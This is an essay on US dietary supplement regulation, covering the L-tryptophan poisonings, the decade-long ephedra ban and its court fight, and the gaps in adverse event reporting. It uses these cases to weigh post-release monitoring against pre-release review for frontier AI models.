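# What US dietary supplement regulation shows about relying on monitoring after release for frontier AI models

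## How supplements and frontier AI models are checked before and after sale

Dietary supplements are vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids and similar substances that people swallow to add to their diet. In the United States, a firm can sell most of them without prior approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that also approves medicines, looks for problems afterwards and must make the case against a product to have it removed. The *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (the 1994 Act) set up this arrangement. The three decades since then offer evidence about what happens to safety when a regulator must find harm after sale instead of checking products first.

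Premarket review is a regulator's check that a product must pass before anyone may sell it. Post-market surveillance means finding and acting on harm from a product already on sale, through reports, inspections, testing and studies. It relies on adverse events, which are harms that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Much of the difficulty is in working out the cause. If a man takes a herbal capsule and has a heart attack a week later, he has had an adverse event, but that alone doesn't show whether the capsule was to blame.

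Governments face a similar choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can require pre-release review, which is testing or approval before a company offers a model to users. Some proposals would instead rely mainly on post-deployment monitoring, which is watching a model's use, behaviour and effects after release. The supplement cases test what monitoring depends on: whether anyone notices the harm, how long that takes, how much goes unreported, and whether the regulator can then act. They can't settle the question for AI, because a company can log, change or stop a hosted model, which runs on computers the company controls, while a supplement maker can't do that to a bottle it has sold. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run, is much more like the bottle.

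### Drugs, food additives and supplements

How American regulators treat a pill depends on which legal category it falls into.

| Category | Who must show what | When |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | The maker shows that the drug is safe and that it works | Before sale |
| Food additive | The maker shows that the additive is safe in its intended use | Before sale |
| Dietary supplement | The FDA shows a "significant or unreasonable risk", or another form of adulteration | After sale |

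The drug route is the most demanding because it requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which Wang (2002) notes in *Dietary Supplements*, a history of supplement law, tend to take a long time. The additive route doesn't require proof of a health benefit, but the maker still has to supply the evidence for approval, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe, in which case it needs no approval.

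The 1994 Act took supplement ingredients out of the legal definition of a food additive and moved the burden of proof from firms, which had to show that an ingredient was safe before selling it, to the government. A supplement is "adulterated", and so unlawful, if it presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury when used as the label suggests, if it contains a new ingredient with too little information to give reasonable assurance of safety, if the Secretary of Health and Human Services personally declares it an imminent hazard, or if it breaks the older rule against harmful substances in food. The government must prove every element of the ground it relies on, and a judge decides the matter afresh instead of deferring to the agency.

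That burden is lighter than it first looks. The bill that the Senate passed in August 1994 would have required the FDA to show, after a formal rulemaking, a "substantial and unreasonable" risk, but the final text says "significant or unreasonable", so either is enough. When the FDA moved against the stimulant herb ephedra in 2004, it took the position that it did not have to prove the substance had caused harm, as The Tan Sheet's *DSHEA "Unreasonable Risk" Standard Does Not Require Proof Of Harm* reported. But the agency still has to gather the evidence of risk itself, for a product whose maker never had to submit any.

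Supplement firms must notify the FDA before selling certain new ingredients, and since December 2007 the 2006 Act has required them to forward reports of serious harm to the agency. The 1994 Act also let the FDA write manufacturing standards for supplements, but the agency didn't finish them until 2007, and they took full effect only in 2010. Even RAPS's *Dietary Supplements and Public Safety* (2019), which defends the 1994 Act in a journal for regulatory professionals, treats this delay as damaging.

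### The L-tryptophan poisonings

The episode that led to the 1994 Act happened in 1989, under the old rules. Health food stores sold capsules of L-tryptophan, an amino acid, which people took for insomnia, premenstrual syndrome and depression. That summer and autumn, some of those people developed crippling muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Doctors later named the illness eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. A 58-year-old woman in New York who had been taking five or six grams a day died of it on 17 September, weeks before anyone recognised an epidemic.

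The authorities acted quickly once they knew about the cases. Archer (1991), deputy director of the FDA's food centre, gave a congressional subcommittee the dates. A field investigator in New Mexico alerted headquarters on 7 November, when there were 30 reported cases and no known deaths. The FDA warned the public on 11 November. On 17 November it asked for a nationwide recall of products supplying 100 milligrams or more a day and ordered foreign shipments detained.

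State health departments supplied the evidence with case-control studies, which compare sick people with similar healthy ones. In New Mexico, all 12 patients had used L-tryptophan, compared with 2 of the 24 healthy people matched with them. In Minnesota, all 12 patients and none of the 12 healthy people had used it. *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome and L-Tryptophan-Containing Products* (1989), a bulletin from the CDC, the federal disease-control agency, reported both results when the national count was 360 cases.

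The L-tryptophan recall seems to have worked. According to Archer, fewer than one per cent of cases began after the FDA requested it. Some firms reformulated their products to contain just under 100 milligrams, so in March 1990 the agency extended the recall to nearly everything with added L-tryptophan. By December 1990 the CDC had counted 1,541 cases, but its system depended on doctors or patients reporting them, and Auerbach and Falk (1991), in *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*, thought the true number was probably several times higher. The FDA later put the deaths at 37 or more.

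Investigators traced most of the cases to one Japanese supplier, Showa Denko. *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (Belongia, Hedberg, Gleich and colleagues, 1990) tied the outbreak to manufacturing conditions there. The company had started using a new strain of bacterium to make L-tryptophan and had also cut the amount of powdered carbon in its process. The two changes coincided, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Nobody has established the cause. Some cases occurred before the suspect batches, and in 2001 the FDA still could not rule out L-tryptophan itself as the cause.

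The law already required premarket review of L-tryptophan supplements, so the lack of a requirement does not explain these events. L-tryptophan in a supplement was an unapproved food additive, and selling it was illegal. In 1972 the FDA had proposed withdrawing its status as a recognised safe ingredient, because animal studies raised doubts about large doses of single amino acids, and in 1977 it began seizing tablets. Then an error in reprinting the regulations put L-tryptophan back on the safe list for some months, and a court held that a manufacturer was entitled to rely on the printed text. The government dropped another case after five years. Archer explained that the agency then left the product alone because such cases used up resources and looked unwinnable "so long as no health problem existed".

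Enforcing the rule would have prevented the poisonings, though partly by luck. It would have kept L-tryptophan off the shelves because of a concern about amino acid balance, which had little to do with what apparently went wrong in the factory. A review that approved the ingredient would probably have missed the danger, since the suspect batches date from late 1988 and early 1989, after years of sales. Manufacturing controls look like better protection against that sort of harm.

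### The campaign for the 1994 Act

The FDA concluded that it had been too lenient. In 1991 its new commissioner, David Kessler, set up a task force, which recommended regulating amino acids as drugs. In June 1993 the agency published its thinking as a first step towards new rules. It was also getting stricter about labels. A 1990 law had made health claims on food possible and left the FDA to choose a standard for supplements. The agency chose the same strict standard that applied to food and rejected nearly all the supplement claims it considered, according to *Overview of Federal Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (Hegefeld, 2000).

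Meanwhile, the FDA's lawyers were arguing that a substance became a food additive when someone put it in a capsule. If courts had accepted this, makers would have had to prove the safety of almost any supplement. In 1993, two federal appeals courts rejected the argument in cases about black currant oil, which the FDA had not shown to be harmful. One court called it an "Alice-in-Wonderland approach". The FDA also conducted raids, and Reason's *Vitamin Squad* (1992) described agents arriving with 20 armed police officers to look for B vitamins.

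The supplement industry used fear of the FDA to rally its customers. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a brochure in health food stores told customers to write to Congress "or kiss your supplements goodby", and that a television advertisement showed a SWAT team seizing the actor Mel Gibson's vitamins. Shops held a "blackout day", when they draped black cloth over the products they said the FDA might take away. Holmes (1994) quoted a lawyer at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, who called the claim that the agency was about to ban vitamins or put them on prescription "the big lie of 1993". He was right about vitamins, but the fear had some basis. The FDA had suggested treating amino acids as drugs, and in the 1970s it had tried to do the same with high-dose vitamins until Congress stopped it.

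There was a serious argument behind the advertising, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, the bill's main sponsor, made it at length in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *To Amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1994). He argued that more than 100 million Americans used supplements and wanted to keep choosing them, and that the FDA already had the power to remove bad products but hardly used it. Since the previous October, he said, it had recommended just two recalls and no seizures or prosecutions of supplement makers. His best example was folic acid. In September 1992 the Public Health Service recommended that all women of child-bearing age get enough of it to prevent birth defects. The FDA did not propose letting labels mention this until October 1993, and in the meantime a seller who told customers about it was breaking the law. The delay was in approving a claim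 rather than a product, but it fairly illustrates the harm that requiring prior approval can do.

Cost was also a factor. RAPS argues that an expensive approval process would have limited the range of products and raised prices. This is hard to dispute for old remedies, because firms can't patent a herb that people have used for centuries and so have little reason to pay for trials of it.

Centuries of use are decent evidence that an ingredient does not cause common, quick harm, but poor evidence about harm that is rare, slow or looks like an ordinary illness. They are no evidence of whether a particular batch is bad. RAPS maintains that every further year on the market strengthens the presumption of safety for the older ingredients, but this is true only if somebody would have noticed the harm.

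Senator Edward Kennedy worried in the same debate that the definition of a supplement was too broad and that the FDA would not be able to remove dangerous products quickly. He was in the minority, as 66 senators had sponsored the bill and more than 250 members of the House had sponsored its counterpart. President Clinton signed the Act on 25 October 1994 and, in his *Statement on Signing the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*, credited an "unofficial army" of health-conscious citizens. The Act also declared the FDA's June 1993 notice null and void.

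### From harm to removal

When the Act passed, about 600 American manufacturers were selling some 4,000 products. FDA officials put the number at 55,000 in 2009, according to *Dietary Supplements* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. *What Should Dietary Supplement Oversight Look Like in the US?* (Richardson, Akkas and Cadwallader, 2022) gives a figure of up to 80,000, in a market worth more than $40 billion a year. These are all estimates, because firms do not have to tell the FDA what they sell. The Act did not cause all of the growth, since interest in self-care was rising anyway. Whatever the cause, there are perhaps twenty times as many products to monitor, and the FDA office that directs supplement policy had a budget of roughly $10.8 million.

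What that office and the rest of the agency depend on is a chain of steps:

1. Someone who takes a product comes to harm.
2. That person, or a doctor, notices that something is wrong.
3. One of them connects it with the product.
4. One of them reports it to the maker or the FDA.
5. The FDA sees a signal, meaning a pattern in the reports that suggests the product may be causing harm and needs investigation.
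6. The FDA proves the risk.
7. The product comes off the market.

If one step fails, the product can stay on sale. Connecting harm to a supplement is a weak point because many people assume that someone has already checked the product. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* cites a 2014 FDA survey in which more than half of vitamin and mineral users thought the government approved these products before sale. A person who believes that has less reason to suspect the pills or to mention them to a doctor.

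Each supplement case below shows which steps of monitoring after sale worked or failed. Monitoring worked for L-tryptophan, but conditions were unusually favorable. The illness was strange enough for doctors to notice and showed up in a routine blood count, whereas heart attacks and liver failure have many common causes. All the raw powder came from Japan, so stopping it at the border amounted to a ban. The FDA also avoided the hardest step, proving that L-tryptophan was dangerous, because it only had to show that nobody had approved it. After the 1994 Act, lack of approval was no longer enough. In 2001 the FDA still could not say what had caused the deaths, but it acknowledged that a firm that believed it had evidence of safety could sell L-tryptophan as a supplement again.

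## Ephedra: ten years from the first reports to a ban

With ephedra the FDA had none of the advantages that had helped it stop L-tryptophan.

Ephedra, or ma huang, is a shrub that Chinese doctors have long used for colds and wheezing. It contains ephedrine and several related stimulants, together called ephedrine alkaloids. Much like adrenaline, they speed up the heart and raise blood pressure. American firms sold ephedra from the 1980s for weight loss, energy and sport, often mixed with a herb that contains caffeine. The industry estimated that about 12 million people were taking it in 1999. If it was harming some of them, the worst cases would look like the heart attacks and strokes that hospitals see every day.

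Firms could sell synthetic ephedrine as an over-the-counter drug for mild asthma, at fixed doses and with warnings, but the FDA had prohibited combinations with caffeine in 1983, according to its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004). Under the 1994 Act, supplement firms could sell ephedrine from the ephedra plant, combined with caffeine, to healthy people for months of dieting.

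### A first attempt at limits

In 1993 the FDA set up a system to collect adverse event reports about supplements, and ephedra soon stood out. The FDA published a notice about ephedra in its medical bulletin in September 1994, the month before the 1994 Act became law. Outside advisers discussed it with the agency in October 1995 and August 1996.

On 4 June 1997, after receiving more than 800 reports of illness and injury, the FDA proposed a rule limiting each serving to less than 8 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids. Labels could not have suggested taking 24 milligrams or more in a day. The American Herbal Products Association, a trade group, recommended higher limits of 25 milligrams a serving and 100 a day. The FDA's rule would also have required labels to tell people to stop after a week, and it would have prohibited mixing ephedra with other stimulants and labelling it for weight loss.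 Although the rule wasn't a ban, it would have ended ephedra's use as a diet product, since people don't lose much weight in a week.

The FDA had to reopen the comment period on its proposal because it had left documents out of the public record. In July 1999 GAO reported that there was good reason to worry about ephedra, but that the FDA should not have based its limits on adverse event reports. On 3 April 2000 the FDA withdrew the proposed limits on dose and duration. It kept a proposed warning label and the proposed prohibition on mixing stimulants, but neither was in force, so federal law still allowed everything it had allowed in 1997.

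GAO's criticism was reasonable. To justify a limit of 8 milligrams, the FDA needed to know how the risk changed with the dose, but its only evidence on this was a collection of individual reports, many of them incomplete. The FDA had to prove more for this limit than it would have for a ban, which would not have required knowing how the risk changed with the dose.

### Why the reports proved so little

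Between 1993 and March 2000 the FDA received 1,173 reports about products known or suspected to contain ephedrine alkaloids, according to *Testimony of Michael F. Mangano*. Mangano, the deputy head of the health department's inspection office, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that, for supplements of all kinds, the agency failed to get 58 per cent of the medical records and 69 per cent of the product samples it asked for. Some people couldn't be traced, others refused for privacy reasons, and some had thrown the bottle away or were keeping it for a lawsuit. Without medical records, an investigator can't tell whether someone who had a stroke after taking ephedra also had an aneurysm or years of untreated high blood pressure.

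Complete records would have helped, but they wouldn't have settled whether ephedra caused the heart attacks and strokes, because young, healthy people occasionally have them anyway. In its 2003 statement *Evidence On The Safety And Effectiveness Of Ephedra*, the FDA pointed out that firms were selling more than 3 billion servings a year by the industry's estimate, so some users would have had heart attacks and strokes by coincidence. Liver failure, by contrast, is so rare without a virus or a toxic drug that reports alone have repeatedly exposed harmful medicines.

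Some ephedra reports gave stronger evidence than others. If a symptom stops when a person gives up the product and returns when they start again, the product is probably responsible. One commenter on the rule found that 26 per cent of the reports over four years documented what happened when the person stopped, and that in 4 per cent the symptom came back on restarting. Such reports are decent evidence about palpitations, but this test cannot be applied to fatal heart attacks.

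One company divided the 800 reports by its estimate of servings sold and got one report for every 8 million servings, which it considered insignificant. The FDA replied that most harm was never reported to it (a study it had commissioned put the share reported below 1 per cent) and that it had no reliable count of users. Both objections are sound, but the same gaps in the data also prevented the FDA from calculating a rate of its own.

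A cleverer approach was to compare ephedra with other supplements. The FDA cited work by Bent and colleagues, who found that ephedra accounted for 64 per cent of serious adverse events reported for supplements but less than 1 per cent of supplement sales. Relative to sales, ephedra had well over 100 times as many reports as other supplements. Publicity may have encouraged people to report ephedra, and people who take stimulants may already be more prone to heart trouble, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

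### Metabolife's complaint files

Most of the complaints about ephedra went to Metabolife International, one of the largest sellers, rather than to the FDA. Customers had been phoning the company about its product Metabolife 356, and the law did not require it to pass their complaints on. The FDA obtained them after the Justice Department asked the company to hand them over, according to RAND, a research institute that later analysed the files.

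The FDA put the number of adverse event reports at about 16,000. GAO told a House subcommittee in July 2003 that 14,684 of the call records described at least one adverse event, and it identified 92 serious ones, including heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths. Congressional staff used a broader definition and found nearly 2,000 significant events, including 3 deaths, 20 heart attacks, 24 strokes and 966 disturbances of heart rhythm. Misuse doesn't explain the worst cases, because customers had followed the company's directions in more than 90 per cent of the strokes, heart attacks, seizures and psychoses for which the staff could find the dose.

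A single firm held over ten times as many complaints as the FDA had received about all ephedra products by March 2000. Several commenters on the rule objected that most of the complaints were mild, and one said some were better described as "side effects". The FDA answered that mild symptoms mattered too, because a racing heart shows that the stimulant is acting on someone who may have heart disease without knowing it.

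The FDA might have banned ephedra sooner if it had seen the files as they came in. The files alone would not have resolved GAO's objection, because they were more of the kind of evidence it had criticised, and most of the call notes had little detail. But an investigator who reaches a caller within weeks can still ask for hospital records and the rest of the bottle. Even a few dozen well-documented serious cases would have been better evidence than the FDA had in 1997.

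Other supplement makers also kept complaints to themselves, as Metabolife did. One manufacturer, which the FDA did not name, told the agency that it kept complaints for its own records. According to Mangano, FDA officials estimated that they had received fewer than ten reports from makers of any supplement. Manufacturers did not have to forward serious complaints to the FDA until the 2006 Act required it.

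### The RAND review

As complaints mounted, the Department of Health and Human Services asked RAND to review all the evidence. Shekelle, Hardy and colleagues published the results in March 2003 as *Efficacy and Safety of Ephedra and Ephedrine for Weight Loss*. They searched nine databases, wrote to regulators and herbal experts abroad for unpublished work, and found 52 controlled trials of ephedra or synthetic ephedrine. Twenty lasted at least eight weeks and had usable data on weight.

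Ephedra helped people lose weight. Those who took it with caffeine-containing herbs lost about 1 kilogram a month more than those on a placebo. No trial lasted longer than six months, so nobody knew whether the weight stayed off. Nobody had tested the herb's effect on athletic performance, although firms sold it for that purpose. Trials of synthetic ephedrine in small groups of healthy men had found an improvement only when it was combined with caffeine.

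In the trials, ephedra and ephedrine multiplied the odds of palpitations, stomach trouble, psychiatric symptoms and effects such as tremor by between 2.2 and 3.6. The trials recorded no deaths, heart attacks or strokes, but they had only a few thousand participants in total. If 3,000 people take a product and none of them has a stroke, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about one in 1,000. Among 12 million users, that risk would mean 12,000 strokes. The true figure was probably far lower, but the trials couldn't show that.

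The reviewers also screened more than 18,000 case reports, most of them from Metabolife's files, and examined 284 in detail. They called a case a "sentinel event" if records confirmed the harm, the person had taken ephedra or ephedrine in the previous 24 hours, and doctors had investigated and excluded other causes. They relaxed the 24-hour rule for psychiatric cases and assumed that Metabolife's other callers met it. Twenty-one ephedra cases qualified: two deaths, four heart attacks, nine strokes, one seizure and five psychiatric cases. Another 43 might have involved ephedra but had other possible causes. Half of the sentinel events, including those for synthetic ephedrine, happened to apparently healthy people under 30.

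CCBJ, a legal trade journal, repeats a figure of nearly 150 deaths in reports about ephedra. Only two deaths passed RAND's test, but a death could fail simply because nobody had done an autopsy or kept the file, and one that passed could still be a coincidence. Neither number is an estimate of how many people ephedra killed.

RAND recommended a case-control study, the method that had worked for L-tryptophan. Such a study had already found that phenylpropanolamine, a related stimulant in appetite suppressants, increased women's risk of stroke by roughly one in 100,000, far too little for any ordinary trial to detect. The FDA had relied heavily on that study when it moved to withdraw the drug. A working group at the National Institutes of Health estimated that an ephedra study would take four to eight years and cost $2 million to $4 million a year. A study started when the FDA published its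 1997 proposal would have finished between 2001 and 2005, but nobody was required to pay for one.

### What the FDA finally relied on

The death of Steve Bechler, a Baltimore Orioles pitching prospect, put ephedra in the news early in 2003. On 28 February the government proposed a tougher warning label and asked for comments on whether ephedra presented an unreasonable risk. The FDA admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that ephedra had caused serious injuries or deaths. It doubted that anyone could produce any soon, because a large trial might be unethical and a case-control study would take years.

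The FDA instead proposed to interpret "unreasonable risk" in the law as a risk that outweighs the product's benefit. It had never before said what the phrase meant. Under this interpretation, even a fairly small or uncertain risk can be enough to remove a product that does people little good.

The FDA published the ban on 11 February 2004, to take effect on 12 April. Its argument started from the pharmacology of ephedrine alkaloids, which raise blood pressure. Sustained high blood pressure across a large group of people leads to more heart attacks and strokes. The drugs can also disturb the heartbeat of someone with heart disease, even after a dose or two. The FDA weighed these risks against modest, short-term weight loss, and found no evidence that it improved anyone's health. The adverse event reports, which described the kinds of harm that the pharmacology would predict, served only as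 supporting evidence.

The most useful new evidence came from a trial that the industry often cited to show that ephedra was safe. Boozer and colleagues had given 83 people ephedra with caffeine for six months and 84 people a placebo. The ephedra group lost about twice as much weight, but their blood pressure was higher than the placebo group's, even though losing weight should have lowered it. A firm could have run a trial of this size and kind before selling the product, and a regulator reviewing the product before sale would very likely have asked for one. Such a trial would have shown the rise in blood pressure and the modest benefit, which is most of what the FDA needed, though it couldn't have measured the number of strokes.

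More than 13,000 comments opposed a ban, many on grounds of personal choice, and the FDA accepted that losing a few pounds to look slimmer had some value to the person doing it. The FDA estimated that the ban's net effect would be between a loss of $47 million and a gain of $125 million a year if buyers had not already taken the health risks into account, and a net loss if they had. There had also been fewer reports about synthetic ephedrine, which carried dose limits and warnings, and this suggests that strict limits might have prevented some of the harm. The FDA rejected limits because it could not identify a safe dose, and because many people with heart disease don't know they have it and so can't heed a warning.

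### The court challenge

Two manufacturers asked a federal court in New Jersey to block the rule before it took effect. The FDA announced that the court had declined to block it immediately, and the ban began on schedule.

A more serious challenge came from Nutraceutical Corporation, a Utah company, which argued that the FDA had no proof of danger at 10 milligrams a day or less. In April 2005 a federal judge in Salt Lake City, Tena Campbell, agreed. The Department of Justice's April 2007 brief, *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, summarises her reasons. She held that the 1994 Act did not call for comparing risks with benefits, and that doing so in effect made manufacturers prove that their products worked. She also held that the FDA had to prove its case for the dose in question, and that failing to identify a safe dose did not prove that a low dose was dangerous.

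The FDA's evidence on low doses came mainly from one pharmacologist, Mario Inchiosa. He took published measurements of how small infusions of adrenaline affect the heart, adjusted for adrenaline being much stronger than ephedrine, and calculated that 9 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids a day could measurably raise heart rate and blood pressure. The judge dismissed this as a "hypothetical mathematical model". Her doubt was understandable, because Inchiosa had extrapolated from a different substance and a measurable rise in blood pressure does not necessarily lead to a stroke.

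The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed her decision on 17 August 2006. It held that "unreasonable" implies weighing risks against benefits, that the burden of proof stayed with the FDA, and that the agency had met it at every dose. It also held that the 1994 Act's rule requiring judges to decide the facts afresh did not apply when a company challenged a regulation, so the FDA was entitled to the usual deference. Another appeals court had already reached the same conclusion. The FDA had assumed that judges would re-examine its factual findings, so its legal position was stronger than it had thought.

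Jonathan Emord, whose firm represented the company, worried that the FDA could now get rid of any product it disliked (*Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling*, SupplySide Supplement Journal). In March 2007, Judge Cassell of the Utah district court then ruled for the FDA (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 2007). The dispute ended on 14 May 2007, nearly ten years after the first proposed rule, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 2007).

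Reports to poison centres had been rising before the ban, from 211 in 1997 to 407 in 1999. Comparing later figures with these would probably overstate the ban's effect, because the FDA expected harm to decline even if it did nothing. Bad publicity and the cost of liability insurance were already driving firms away from ephedra, and some states had already banned it. Firms also replaced it with other stimulants, so fewer ephedra poisonings did not necessarily mean fewer poisonings from diet products.

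### Weak law or weak enforcement

Supplement firms and their allies say the FDA had the power to act all along. Benninger (2022), an executive at a trade publisher, blames the ban on bad behaviour by some companies and on the FDA's unwillingness to enforce the 1994 Act. He writes that responsible firms wanted regulators to step in, and quotes the president of the American Herbal Products Association, who called for enforcement in 2002.

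The dates partly support his view. The FDA banned ephedra under a clause that had been available since October 1994, and Congress did not have to amend it. In November 1997, a government commission urged the agency to act swiftly on products such as ephedra. After the FDA decided in early 2003 that the clause allowed it to weigh risk against benefit, it finished the rule in less than a year. It could have adopted that reading much sooner. The three years after the withdrawal in 2000 are particularly hard to defend, because the agency still considered ephedra a public health concern but put no new limits on it.

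But the trade association's record supports his argument less. In October 2000 it joined three other industry groups in petitioning the FDA to drop what was left of the 1997 proposal and adopt an industry standard instead. The association's recommended limit of 100 milligrams a day was higher than the dose that raised blood pressure in the Boozer trial. The industry did ask regulators to act, but on terms that would have kept ephedra on sale as a diet product.

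The lawsuit also suggests that the FDA had reason to be cautious. The first judge to rule on the FDA's reading of the law rejected it, even with the Boozer trial and the RAND review in the record. If the agency had acted in 2000, it might well have lost, because it would have had neither of these and a recent GAO report had criticised its evidence.

The FDA moved faster when it didn't have to prove a risk. In October 2001 it seized $2.8 million worth of synthetic ephedrine products labeled as supplements. Synthetic ephedrine can't legally be a supplement ingredient, so the agency only had to show that the products contained it, and in 2002 the manufacturer agreed to have them destroyed. Herbal ephedra products, which had the same main stimulant, stayed on sale for more than two years after the seizure.

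## Adverse event reports: how much harm the system caught

Ephedra accounted for well over a third of the adverse event reports on supplements the FDA received in the 1990s, but those reports weren't enough to justify a dose limit. For most other products, the agency had a few reports or none.

*Adverse Event Reporting For Dietary Supplements* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2001), the review behind Mangano's testimony to the Senate, gives the totals. From 1994 to 1999 the FDA received 2,547 reports about supplements of every kind, or about 425 a year, while more than 100 million Americans were taking them. In 1999 alone it received 280,000 reports about drugs and biological medicines. Manufacturers sent 90 per cent of those, because the law required drug companies, but not yet supplement makers, to report.

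A low count can mean that supplements rarely hurt people, or that people rarely report it when they do. To tell which, the FDA would have needed to know its capture rate, the share of adverse events that are reported to it. The inspectors cited a survey in which 12 per cent of people who used herbal products, or 11.9 million people, had noticed side effects. Most of these were presumably mild, but if only one in a thousand of those people had a serious side effect, that would be nearly 12,000 cases, more than four times the number of reports the FDA received about all supplements in six years.

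### Calls to poison centres

The inspectors also compared the FDA's count with that of poison centres, which give free medical advice by phone. In 1999 the centres received about 13,000 reports about supplements and the FDA received 460. *Comments on HHS OIG Study of Adverse Event Reporting for Dietary Supplements* (2000), by the consumer group Public Citizen, gives 35,400 reports to poison centres from 1994 to 1999, against roughly 3,000 to the FDA.

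This gap may exaggerate how much the FDA was missing, because people also call poison centres when a toddler has swallowed a handful of vitamins or an adult has taken too many. The centres received 145,775 calls about supplements from 2008 to 2010, but GAO found that only 4,863 cases involved a bad reaction in someone who had used the product as directed. The FDA received 3,827 reports in those years. If the same share of the 13,000 reports from 1999 involved such reactions, there would have been only about 430 of them, slightly fewer than the FDA received.

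Calls to poison centres could still have helped. In March 2008, poison centres and health officials in Florida, Georgia and Tennessee began hearing about muscle cramps, hair loss and joint pain in people who took Total Body Formula or a sister product. The CDC used the poison centres' national database to find other states with similar cases.

But the FDA had no regular access to that database. In 2012 the centres' association quoted it $800,000 for four years of data, discounted from almost $76 million. The FDA's budget for processing and monitoring supplement reports was nearly $400,000 in 2011. So nobody could check how many poison centre callers also appeared in the FDA's files. If few did, both systems were missing a lot of harm.

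### What the reports left out

Many of the reports from the 1990s contained too little information to investigate. The FDA couldn't work out the ingredients of 32 per cent of the 3,574 products that people named, and it had no label for 77 per cent. It couldn't just buy another bottle and read the label, because supplements sold under one name often differ. Inspectors found one product in three places with the same name and packaging, but each version listed different ingredients.

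Finding the maker could be just as hard. After the FDA received two reports of comas linked to one product, its investigators looked for the firm and found a post office box whose owner had moved away and closed the account. They located the firm only after more reports came in.

Even complete reports wouldn't have given the FDA a rate of harm, because it didn't know how many people took each product. For prescription drugs, the number of prescriptions filled gives a good idea of how many people take them. Without that information, a list of the most reported products can be badly misleading. Of the ten supplements with the most mandatory reports from 2008 to 2011, six were multivitamins and only two were weight-loss products. The most likely explanation is that a great many people take multivitamins.

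A firm that knows its sales can at least estimate how many people use its product, and so calculate a rate of reported adverse events. The maker of two red yeast rice supplements, which people take to lower cholesterol, estimated that they had 3.9 million users by the end of 2023, against 1,904 reported adverse events, or about one for every 2,000 users. A European Food Safety Authority panel considered the estimate in its *Scientific Opinion on additional scientific data related to the safety of monacolins* (2025) and repeated its earlier doubts about such calculations. One obvious problem is that the number of reported events still depends on who chooses to report.

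### From reports to signals

The FDA meant these reports to provide signals rather than proof, and it would then check the signals against medical studies, expert advice or laboratory tests. Sometimes one good report was enough to start an investigation. In 1997 a woman told the FDA that she had felt sick and had an irregular heartbeat after taking a supplement labelled as containing plantain, a herb. The agency investigated and found that the product was contaminated with *Digitalis lanata*, a plant containing powerful heart stimulants. It then found other plantain products that might be contaminated, warned the public and asked the makers to recall them.

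Monitoring worked well in that case because the FDA could find the poison in the product, so it didn't have to rule out coincidence, which it had to do with ephedra.

Successes like this were uncommon. The inspectors could document only 32 safety actions connected with adverse event reports between January 1994 and June 2000. Fifteen were recall requests and nine were consumer warnings. The true number may be somewhat higher, since the FDA's records were poor and it wasn't always clear whether a report had prompted an action.

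Three trade associations criticised the review, partly because the inspectors hadn't examined how the FDA ran the system. That criticism had some merit, because the FDA had built a database that put all of a product's ingredients in a single field, which made it hard to search for every product containing ephedra, for example. It also published reports online without assessing them, so a search for "lettuce" returned four adverse events, including two deaths. Congress wasn't to blame for those problems. But even with better software, the FDA wouldn't have known what was in a product whose maker had never had to register it. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the system needed new legal powers as well as better management. Its recommendations included requiring firms to report serious harm, at least for some products.

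### The 2006 Act

Congress went further and required adverse event reporting for all supplements. It passed the 2006 Act on 9 December that year, after more than a decade of relying on voluntary reports, according to Food Safety Magazine. The requirement took effect in December 2007. The supplement industry supported the law.

The firm named on the label, whether it made, packed or distributed the product, must send the FDA any report it receives of a serious adverse event in the United States. It has 15 business days to do so and must include a copy of the label. Serious events include deaths, life-threatening experiences, hospital stays, birth defects, and cases where a patient needed treatment to prevent one of these. The firm must also pass on any further medical details it learns over the following year. The label must carry a US address or phone number so that people can complain.

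A firm's duty to report applies even if it doesn't believe that its product caused the harm, and sending a report doesn't count as admitting that it did. This is sensible, because a firm that had to decide on the cause first would usually have a reason to blame something else. Doctors and customers still have no duty to report anything.

Firms must keep records of milder complaints for six years and show them to inspectors, but they don't have to submit them. Under these rules, Metabolife would have had to forward callers' reports of heart attacks and strokes within about three weeks, but not the far more numerous complaints of racing hearts and sleeplessness.

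Nearly all the complaints that supplement firms receive are mild. *Serious Adverse Events Reported with Dietary Supplement Use in the United States* covers 41,121 adverse events reported to supplement companies over two and a half years, of which 203, or 0.48 per cent, were serious. Weight-loss products accounted for 69 per cent of the serious events. The data came from two manufacturers, according to NutraIngredients' *Less than 1% of more than 40,000 adverse supplement events were serious* (2019). Staff of the manufacturers' reporting contractor and of a trade group wrote the paper, and they had an interest in a low figure. Still, the figure isn't implausible, since upset stomachs are common and hospital stays are rare.

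GAO recommended in 2009 that the FDA ask for the power to collect the mild and moderate reports as well. A Senate bill in 2010 would have required firms to send them, but it didn't pass. One reasonable objection is that an office with $400,000 to spend could easily be overwhelmed by complaints about indigestion. For stimulants, though, a surge in reports of palpitations might warn the FDA well before the first stroke.

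### What mandatory reporting changed

The 2006 Act quickly increased reporting. The FDA received 350 reports in 2007, all voluntary, then 1,119 in 2008 and 2,480 in 2011. From 2008 to 2011 it received 6,307 reports, 71 per cent of them mandatory reports from firms. The 6,307 reports included 92 deaths, 512 life-threatening conditions and 1,836 hospital stays.

Nearly all of the growth came from firms, whose mandatory reports almost tripled in those four years while voluntary reports stayed at roughly 460 a year. FDA officials attributed the increase to stricter enforcement and to lawsuits that had made companies nervous about hiding complaints. So the rising count is good evidence that firms were obeying the law more often, but very weak evidence that supplements were becoming more dangerous.

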